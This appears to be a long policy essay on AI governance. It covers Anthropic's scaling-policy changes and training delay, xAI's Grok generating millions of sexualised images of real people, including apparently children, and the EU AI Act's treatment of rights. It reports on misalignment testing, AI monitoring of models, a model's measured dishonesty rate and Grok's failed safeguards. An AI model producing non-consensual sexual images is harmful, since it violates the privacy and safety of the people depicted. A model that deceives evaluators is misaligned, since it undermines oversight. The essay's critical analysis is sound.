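On 10 November Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible, and acting on a forecast is sensible when the evidence always comes late. But Anthropic had withheld some of its forecasts, so readers could not check the conclusion.

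Under version 3.4, once this threshold is met, Anthropic must keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It must also finish its security projects, test its models systematically for misalignment and report on the results. It does not have to stop, but the policy requires a delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

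### A delay the policy did not demand

Twenty days later Anthropic announced a delay anyway. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) also described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help develop more capable ones.

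This is step 4 on the outcome scale, but its cause is uncertain. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. The research threshold may have contributed, since the measures match the risks it is meant to identify. Public pressure may also have contributed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several safety researchers had broken with the company, a coalition had declared it unsafe and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters. The protesters objected mainly to AI that builds its own successors.

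Anthropic had listed its shares that month, and they rose about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will punish any delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is a far higher bar for stopping than the 2023 promise, under which one model without adequate safeguards was enough to require a stop.

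### Was the promise worth keeping?

One of the two main reasons Anthropic gives for dropping it is that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, especially in biology. Claude passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory study, but the results were still ambiguous, and better models had appeared by the time the study ended.

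Governments are likely to be hard to persuade when the evidence is ambiguous, but that is a poor reason to give up a promise. Anthropic had already acted under uncertainty with Claude Opus 4, when it applied the safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. OpenAI did much the same with Astra.

The argument about collective action is stronger. If Anthropic stopped while careless rivals carried on, the public would still face the danger and Anthropic would have less influence over it. Some measures may also be beyond any company. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged that full protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a good case against an open-ended pause but a much weaker one against a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic has now shown that it can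 manage a delay of that length, and it could have promised such delays in version 3.0.

Critics object that people had relied on the promise. Williams and Freund report that many had understood it as binding, that Anthropic never corrected them, and that some now trust its other commitments less. Eleven companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them. Amodei says that many employees chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. Pointing to the escape clause is a poor answer to these people, because Anthropic had put it in a footnote.

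Williams and Freund also criticized the new version at first but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused. If it had kept the promise to pause in its policy and then used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down the danger. The old thresholds also gave it a reason not to admit crossing one, since that would have been expensive. They prefer a company that is open about its limits to one that makes a promise it won't keep.

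Williams and Freund are right about the incentives. Anthropic's admission in November that it had met the research threshold supports them, since the company might have been slower to admit this if doing so had obliged it to stop. But a promise that a company might break still has some value, because breaking it is embarrassing. As they concede, a Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable and then justified a release would not cause the same outcry as a broken promise.

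They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside audits, and limit how quickly companies may use powerful models to build better ones.

### Who could object

Employees have the most detailed rights under the policy. They can report a suspected breach anonymously, and Anthropic must investigate. Anthropic also promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, although until July 2026 all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to see them. The reporting procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thought that version 3.0 was itself a mistake could not use it to object.

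Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose some of its directors. Since April 2026 the Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the Trust and the board must approve the report. The Trust has less power over the policy itself, because the board must consult it about changes but can then overrule it.

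External reviewers can criticise Anthropic's reasoning but can't stop it from deploying a model. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

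Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it removed nothing. For the November review it could only redact confidential information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. Reviews can at least change what Anthropic publishes. METR (2026) issued a second version of its review of the first Risk Report that anticipated changes to the public text. An outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic met the threshold on the basis of future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts.

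Nobody else has standing under the policy. A hospital or a Claude user can write to Anthropic, but the company does not have to answer. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it relied on export controls rather than any promise Anthropic had made.

Investors were better placed than the public to learn about the research threshold. Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. US law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, but being at risk of dying in a catastrophe does not by itself give people a comparable claim over a misleading Risk Report.

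### A right and a promise

Those people do have a right to life, and revising the policy cannot take it away. States must still protect that right, and under the UN Guiding Principles Anthropic should still avoid contributing to violations of it. The promise to pause, however, existed only because Anthropic had made it, so it ended when Anthropic deleted it.

A company can abandon a human rights policy as easily as a scaling policy. Meta adopted a human rights policy in 2021 and could drop it, just as it loosened its rules on hateful conduct in 2025. Its users would lose whatever procedures the policy had given them, but they would keep their right to privacy, and those in the European Union could still sue under data protection law. In a country without such a law, users might have a right that no court would enforce against Meta, and in practice it may protect them little more than an abandoned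 policy would.

A rights-based approach also limits the justifications a company can use. Anthropic weighs the risks of its models against their benefits to the world, and may consider that rivals are worse. The UN principles rule out such offsetting and make no exception for companies with careless competitors.

Anthropic could reply that a careless rival's victims also have a right to life, and that it protects them by staying at the frontier and setting an example. A rights assessor would have to take this argument seriously but would want evidence for it. The best evidence is that OpenAI and Google adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. But Anthropic's example could now lead other companies to weaken their commitments. Williams and Freund worry that they will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to do so without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

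## Grok's image editing

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down over dangers already listed in their policies. Elon Musk's company xAI also had a policy, but it did not cover the harm that xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused at the end of 2025. Grok had an account on X, xAI's social network, where users could publicly send it requests.

### Eleven days

On 29 December 2025, Grok gained an image-editing feature. Users began replying to photographs of real people with requests to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over nine days, compared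 with 311,762 in the nine days before.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised by taking a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. CCDH also counted 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

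Sampling error has little effect on the first estimate. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of this size is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its 95% range is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

Mistakes in sorting the images could matter more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH used an AI tool to sort them, but a CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. CCDH counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. It also didn't consider the prompts, so the 3 million images include some of people who never existed, and nobody knows how many of the real people had consented.

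Other counts support the scale. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women and arrived at 1.8 million, a figure they call conservative. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of a separate sample of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing.

### What xAI's framework covered

When the feature launched, xAI was working under its *Risk Management Framework*, updated in August (xAI, 2025). The framework covered malicious use and loss of control, and set only two numerical limits for releasing a model.

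| Danger | Limit or safeguard |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None added, because xAI judged the risk acceptable |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | The model's general training to refuse |
| Loss of control | The model must be dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure |
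| Sexualised images of real people | Not mentioned |

For malicious use, the framework focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI (2025) replaced it on 30 December, the day after the feature appeared. The new version covered the same dangers but used a California law's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowers the threshold to death or serious injury for more than 50 people in a single incident.

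However, the law's threshold can be crossed only if the model also does one of three things. It must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. Undressing a woman in a photograph at a user's request is none of these, so three million such images could not have crossed the threshold, regardless of the number of victims.

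The closest rule was xAI's basic refusal policy, under which xAI trained its models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others. Sharing intimate images without consent is a crime in the UK, so the policy could arguably cover the worst requests. But a request like "put her in a bikini" does not show clear intent to commit a crime, and the framework set no refusal rate that Grok had to reach on such requests before a launch.

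xAI also presented Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because staff could watch how the public used it and respond quickly. That made X's users, and the people in their photographs, part of the test. Ten days passed between the launch and the first restriction.

In June 2026, after the scandal, xAI (2026) named four main areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Sexualised images were still not among them. The new version does allow xAI to re-examine a model when building it into another product materially increases the risk, which would have suited Grok's addition to X. It also mentions community consultation as a possible way to study effects on vulnerable groups. Both provisions concern what xAI calls systemic risks, and it is unclear whether sexualised images would count.

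xAI is not unusual in this, since such policies tend to keep to categories chosen in advance, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found.

### The same feature under a rights assessment

An HRIA would have begun with a list of the people the feature could affect. Grok could edit any photograph a user gave it, so the people most at risk were those in the photographs, who might never have used Grok or even X.

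| Person | Rights at stake |
|---|---|
| A woman who posts a picture of herself | Privacy, reputation, freedom from sex discrimination and violence |
| A nurse in a friend's group photograph, who has no account on X | The same, and possibly her job |
| A politician or journalist | Also free expression and taking part in public life, if abuse drives her off X |
| A child in a parent's holiday picture | Protection from sexual exploitation, privacy, healthy development |
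| A teenager who edits a classmate's photograph | As a user, protection from a tool that makes a serious offence very easy |

These cases are realistic. Engadget's account of CCDH's sample mentions a selfie a child took before school, a healthcare worker in uniform and Sweden's deputy prime minister.

A CRIA would add most to the last two rows of the table. A general assessment might cover children only as victims of adults, whereas a CRIA would also cover teenagers who use the feature on each other. It would have included asking teenagers what happens at school once such a picture circulates. It would also have required a plan for small children, who can't report an image they don't know exists.

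The harm would have been easy to rank, unlike those in BSR's study of Meta's encryption. Sexual images of children are grave by any standard, a huge number of people could use the feature, and nobody can withdraw an image once others have copied it. CCDH found that even after X removed posts, the images remained available at their direct URLs.

The harm was also close to certain. Conger and colleagues note that websites for making fake nudes had existed for years, and that one forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. xAI itself had given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. The harm could be foreseen, because BSR's 2025 assessment of generative AI had already described people using image generators to put real children's faces on nude bodies,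 and what each company in the chain could do about it.

An assessor would then have worked out how closely X and xAI were connected to the harm. xAI's model made the images and Grok's account on X published them, so under the UN Guiding Principles both companies very probably contributed to the harm and owed the victims a remedy. X at first emphasised its users' responsibility, telling reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That position would be reasonable for a company that merely carries messages.

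The obvious advice to xAI was to make Grok refuse to sexualise photographs of real people, and to withhold the feature until outside testers had tried and failed to bypass the refusals. xAI could also have let people exclude their photographs from editing, much as Google lets celebrities opt out of its database. These limits would have slightly restricted a swimwear shop or a satirist, and the tests might have taken a few days.

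### Assessments the law already required

Neither X nor xAI was free to skip assessment altogether, because X operated in the European Union and the UK.

The EU's Digital Services Act puts special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services. These risks include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and harm to minors. Platforms must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing the design of their services. Article 42 requires them to report the results to the European Commission and later publish them.

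This covers much the same subject matter as a rights assessment. The law's preamble encourages platforms to involve groups that their services may affect, but does not require it. The Commission maintains that X should have sent it a special report on any Grok functions with a critical impact before introducing them.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, the platform must also carry out a separate risk assessment for them. Both duties applied by the end of July 2025. A platform must update the assessments before it makes any significant change to its service, as Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, pointed out when it began investigating X.

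| | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| New assessment needed before | A function likely to have a critical impact on risk | Any significant change to the service |
| Who receives it | The Commission, and later the public | Ofcom, if it formally asks |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The second row shows a weakness of the British system. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X Twitter under the Online Safety Act* confirms that companies need not submit a completed assessment unless Ofcom demands it, so a missing one may go unnoticed until after the harm has occurred.

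X published three risk reports under the EU law. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although it was built into the platform. One report called images of child sexual abuse a "highly adversarial area" but still rated their spread on X as low risk. On child protection, the reports mostly covered age checks to keep minors off parts of X, which don't protect a child whose picture someone else has posted.

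Vergnolle distinguishes three versions of Grok and concludes that it was either part of X's service or a related system, which Article 34 also covers. X might respond that Grok was a separate product. Vergnolle's conclusion is persuasive for the account that posted images directly on X, but harder to apply to Grok's own app and website.

### What X changed, and after what

| Date in 2026 | Change | What came before it |
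|---|---|---|
| 8 January | X limited Grok's image creation to paying users | A week of bad publicity, and Ofcom's demand for an explanation by 9 January |
| 14 January | X said that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January |
| By 14 October | X closed a gap that let users without a verified age see some pornography | Ofcom raised the problem with X |

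xAI had reason to act sooner. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's account on or before 3 January that admitted "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot's post is a doubtful kind of admission, but news organisations around the world were reporting the same thing. X also had a commercial reason to wait. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

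The first change is step 3 on the outcome scale because it closed the function to most users. It greatly reduced the number of images, but people could still pay to commit the same abuse. The second is step 2 because it filtered a feature that otherwise stayed open, and it dealt with the harm more directly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that some of X's limits applied only in certain jurisdictions. The third change was not directly connected to the Grok reports.

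Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had ordered the January changes. Publicity probably explains most of the first change, since it came before any country had blocked Grok. The two blocks and the British investigation very likely contributed to the second, which followed them closely, but so many governments were threatening action by then that nobody outside X can say which of them had the most influence.

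The fixes were incomplete. Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis afterwards but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its app and website continued to let users make sexual content in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (October 2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even after users said the subjects had not consented.

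### Eleven months of investigation

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent the special report. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided, and the Commission had announced no finding or fine over Grok.

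A case against Meta gives an idea of how long such cases take. On the same day, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced provisional findings about scam advertisements, in proceedings that began in April 2024. The Commission criticised Meta for failing to assess properly how severe and how likely the scams were. So the law lets officials judge the quality of an assessment as well as its existence, but in Meta's case that took more than two and a half years. The case against X ought to be simpler, because X's reports left Grok out.

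Ofcom moved faster at the start. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. In February it began an audit in which its researchers tried out Grok on X with their own accounts (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside whether X had properly assessed risks to children. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says it made no findings on that question and may return to it. By then Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision against X, so there was no fine.

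Ofcom also decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act applies to search engines, sites that publish pornography and services that let users share content with each other, and that many chatbots are none of these. The Act could therefore cover a model's public answers on X but not the same model's private answers elsewhere.

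### Who could complain

Standing here mostly means being able to make X or a regulator consider a complaint about an existing image. Under the Digital Services Act, anyone may notify X of illegal content, including people without an account. Only people who use the service, and organisations acting for them, have the right to complain to a national regulator about the platform's own conduct, so the nurse in her friend's photograph might not have it. In Britain, platforms must accept reports and complaints from users and from non-users who are the subject of a post. Ofcom can use such complaints as evidence but does not settle individual cases.

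Victims could usually expect, at most, that a post would be removed, and even that was unreliable. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January. One woman, quoted by Conger and colleagues, replied to an image of herself on 5 January with a demand to delete it, but she had no say over whether Grok would make another.

Twenty-eight women's groups and other campaigners asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. By late January neither company had done so, although both had removed similar apps from other developers. Researchers could have warned about the danger, but Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into sexualised images by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

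Victims can also go to court. Vergnolle mentions lawsuits that accuse xAI of training Grok on child abuse images and leaving out industry-standard safeguards. If the lawsuits succeed, a court could award compensation, which neither the Commission nor Ofcom has obtained for anyone.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

An amendment to the AI Act has banned AI systems that make such images in the EU since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that day in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Act separately puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Faisal (2026) describes two prohibitions in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. The first covers realistic fake pictures, video or sound that expose a recognisable person's intimate parts or show them in sexually explicit activity without their explicit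 consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

A general-purpose chatbot can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. This rule is more direct than a duty to assess because a provider can't satisfy it by writing a report, and a victim's advocate doesn't have to prove that the provider overlooked a risk.

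But the ban would not cover all the images made in January. Many of those CCDH counted showed people in swimwear or underwear, and a picture of a woman in a bikini may not show her intimate parts or any explicit activity. An assessor would still treat it as a serious violation of her privacy. Enforcement has also barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect.

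### Was this only a failure to obey?

A defender of either method could say that the Grok case does not show that the method fails, because the companies ignored the rules they had. There is considerable evidence that they did. The law called for assessments before risky changes, but X's published reports never dealt with Grok. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that a week after publishing the August version of its own framework, xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well above the framework's limit of 50%. According to internal documents that Vergnolle describes, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A company with so few people working on safety is unlikely to do much with a better questionnaire. Vergnolle similarly doubts that adding new provisions to the law is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones.

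The defence mostly succeeds for rights assessments. Neither company is known to have carried out an HRIA or a CRIA of the feature, and any competent assessment would have found the danger. The method still shares a weakness with X's reports because the company decides what to include. If X had commissioned an excellent human rights study of its platform but left Grok out, the outcome could have been the same. Preventing that would require a regulator to check the scope before launch, and no regulator in the EU or the UK did so for Grok.

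The defence fails for thresholds. xAI could have followed its framework fully and still launched the same feature on the same day, because the framework had no test that the feature could fail. If such policies are meant only for catastrophes, as defenders may argue, then the rules for lesser harms must also be able to stop a launch. The only other relevant rule in xAI's framework was a general instruction to refuse to help with serious crimes.

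xAI could have fixed this without a new method. It already had a limit for biology and chemistry, where a model could answer no more than 1 in 20 restricted questions, and it could have set one for sexualised edits of real people. The number would have needed more thought, though. At 1 in 20, a million requests would still have produced 50,000 images.

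## The EU AI Act: fundamental rights treated as risks

The ban on nudification tools is unusual within the EU AI Act. For most dangers to fundamental rights, which are the rights in the EU's charter, the Act bans nothing outright and instead requires organisations to assess and reduce the risk. Some organisations that use AI must carry out a rights assessment, while the makers of the most capable models must look for very large-scale dangers, much as they do under their own safety policies.

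### Two duties in one law

The Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT-6 Astra, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which is a product built on a model. A system generally counts as high-risk if its maker intends it for certain sensitive purposes, including choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets welfare benefits. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before the first use of most of these systems. The duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

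A welfare office, for example, will have to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and how it could harm them. It must also say who will supervise the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to a regulator. The Act encourages but does not require the office to consult the people affected. Article 27 sets no level of harm at which the office must give up the system.

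This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In the preamble, printed in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The rules will apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

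The duty on model makers has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The duty covers models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has it. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU, either through the model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

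Most of the argument since has been about how to read those two parts together.

### How rights moved through the Code's drafts

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign and use to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code with comments from about 1,000 participants. They planned from the start to borrow the logic of companies' own thresholds, and the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) suggested if-then rules like Anthropic's.

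| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Place of fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Large-scale discrimination is one of the six |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A main list | Discrimination stays on it, other rights are "additional" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | All optional, including discrimination |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must consider them, then decide whether they are systemic |

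The four compulsory risks are cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already worked on most of these. The optional list in the third draft was much longer. According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), it included threats to privacy, free expression and democratic elections, as well as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

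For each compulsory risk, a company had to define levels of danger and name one it would not accept, but it did not have to do this for optional risks. The digital rights group CDT Europe pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) that outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had selected, so nobody was obliged to check what it had left out.

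Eight politicians who had negotiated the Act, from the centre-right to the Greens, wrote in protest to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) called the reinterpretation "dangerous, undemocratic" and said they had never intended to make these assessments voluntary. Campaign groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, then protested in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

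### The drafters' reasons

The drafters wrote in the third draft that other laws were better suited to addressing these risks, naming the EU's rules on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, and the rest of the AI Act. They also wanted to make compliance easy by building on companies' existing safety frameworks. The second reason is weak because, as the campaign groups replied, all but one of those frameworks ignored human rights and child abuse images, and a law that copies existing practice will not change it much.

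Another argument was that harm to rights arises in the product, not the model. This is partly true, since whether somebody loses a job because of a biased model depends on how an employer uses it. But Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that some popular models were trained on data that contained images of child sexual abuse, and that usually only the model's maker can inspect and clean that data. A small firm that builds an app on such a model can add a filter but can't undo the training.

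The drafters argued that the legal definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that quite ordinary models can also cause discrimination or leak personal data. The negotiators answered that a model can also qualify because of its reach. They said the drafters had confused the test for which models must be assessed with the list of harms to assess them for.

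The drafters have a reasonable textual case, since the Act says "specific". But the definition also names fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. A reading that makes all of this optional gives those words little effect. CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that finding holds generally, some discrimination grows with capability and would meet even the drafters' test.

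### What the final Code settled

The final code of practice brought fundamental rights back in July 2025, but in a weaker position than the four named risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must list possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, before a major decision such as releasing a model. Georgetown University's CSET adds that they must consider more than a model's capabilities, including, for instance, its tendency to make things up. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiators, said the text now contained important provisions on rights, although he also thought the companies had won important concessions.

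The company still decides which items on its list are systemic. It could list privacy, conclude that weaker models also leak personal data, and stop there. The chairs of the drafting group encouraged this reading in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, where they asked the Commission to enforce the duty only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies and were concerned that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. The Commission could have addressed that concern by raising the threshold, without changing the list of harms.

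The Code has had some effect on companies' documents. OpenAI's framework for its legal duties covers manipulation, although the company had dropped persuasion from its own list of tracked dangers. The xAI case is less encouraging, because the company signed the safety chapter in the summer of 2025 but still left sexualised images out of its December framework. The Commission could not yet impose fines, so this case tests the Code's influence rather than its enforcement.

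### What falls between the two duties

The same chatbot can fall under one duty, the other or neither, depending on who is using it and for what.

| Situation | FRIA from December 2027 | Must the model's maker assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| A novice asks for help with a pathogen | No | Yes, always |
| A welfare office uses a system built on the model to judge claims | Yes | Only if the maker finds the risk systemic |
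| A private employer uses one to rank applicants | No, though other high-risk rules apply | Same |
| A teenager confides in the chatbot every night | No | Same |
| The chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real teacher | No | Same |

The last two rows describe ordinary use of a general chatbot. Such a product is not normally high-risk, because its maker does not intend it for any of the listed purposes. Every protection in those rows therefore depends on the maker's own judgement about which risks are systemic. Dependence on a chatbot might be a systemic risk to public health if it affected a million teenagers, but plainly not if it affected only one. The Code leaves it to OpenAI or Character.AI's successor to conclude that its own model poses such a risk, if the law covers that model at all.

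Other rules fill part of the gap. The Act bans systems that exploit a child's age to distort the child's behaviour and cause significant harm, and a parent might invoke this ban after the harm has occurred. Data protection law gives the teacher a claim over false statements. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines.

The employer's case shows a different problem. The maker of a high-risk recruitment tool must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or technical information. If the bias comes from a model that another company trained, CDT argues, the toolmaker may be unable to remove it, and the Code entitled it to little information about the model. The company that trained the model has the means to remove the bias but no definite duty to do so. The toolmaker could choose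 a different model, which would put some pressure on the supplier.

### Is it wrong to treat a right as a risk?

Some human rights advocates object to classing rights violations as risks at all. In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco, speaking for a foundation that works in Southeast Asia, writes that violations described this way "suddenly become probabilities that can be managed", or even accepted for the sake of a better future. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) makes a related criticism of people who concentrate on catastrophic AI risks. The campaign group calls their approach "radically utilitarian", meaning that they judge a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare.

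The argument behind these objections has three steps:

1. A right belongs to an individual person.
2. A risk score adds up effects on many people, so gains to some can offset losses to others.
3. Anyone who manages rights by such a score will therefore treat some violations as a tolerable cost.

The first step is largely correct, since a welfare office can't justify wrongly refusing a disabled woman's claim by telling her that other claimants now get their money sooner. But a right that belongs to one person may still have limits, as most rights do. In *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab propose judging such limits in AI much as BSR judged client-side scanning, by asking whether they are necessary and proportionate, but they also require a basis in law. Software that limits a teenager's privacy by scanning their messages might pass this test if it looks for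 signs of suicide risk, but almost certainly wouldn't if the scan were for advertising.

EU lawmakers applied this test to their own ban on nudification tools because the ban restricts free expression and the freedom to run a business. In the preamble, they defend the ban as closely tailored, citing its narrow scope and its exception for consent.

Rights lawyers weigh competing interests, but unlike someone adding up welfare, they also require a measure to be necessary. A measure that helps a million people can still fail if a milder one would have worked nearly as well. A few rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, have no exceptions, so no benefit can justify violating them.

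The second step holds for only some scores. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and its definition does not include benefits to other people. Courts can also assess risks to rights without offsetting them against such benefits. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that a man Italy wanted to deport to Tunisia faced a real risk of ill-treatment there. Because the right not to be ill-treated is absolute, the court refused to weigh that risk against the danger he might pose to people in Italy.

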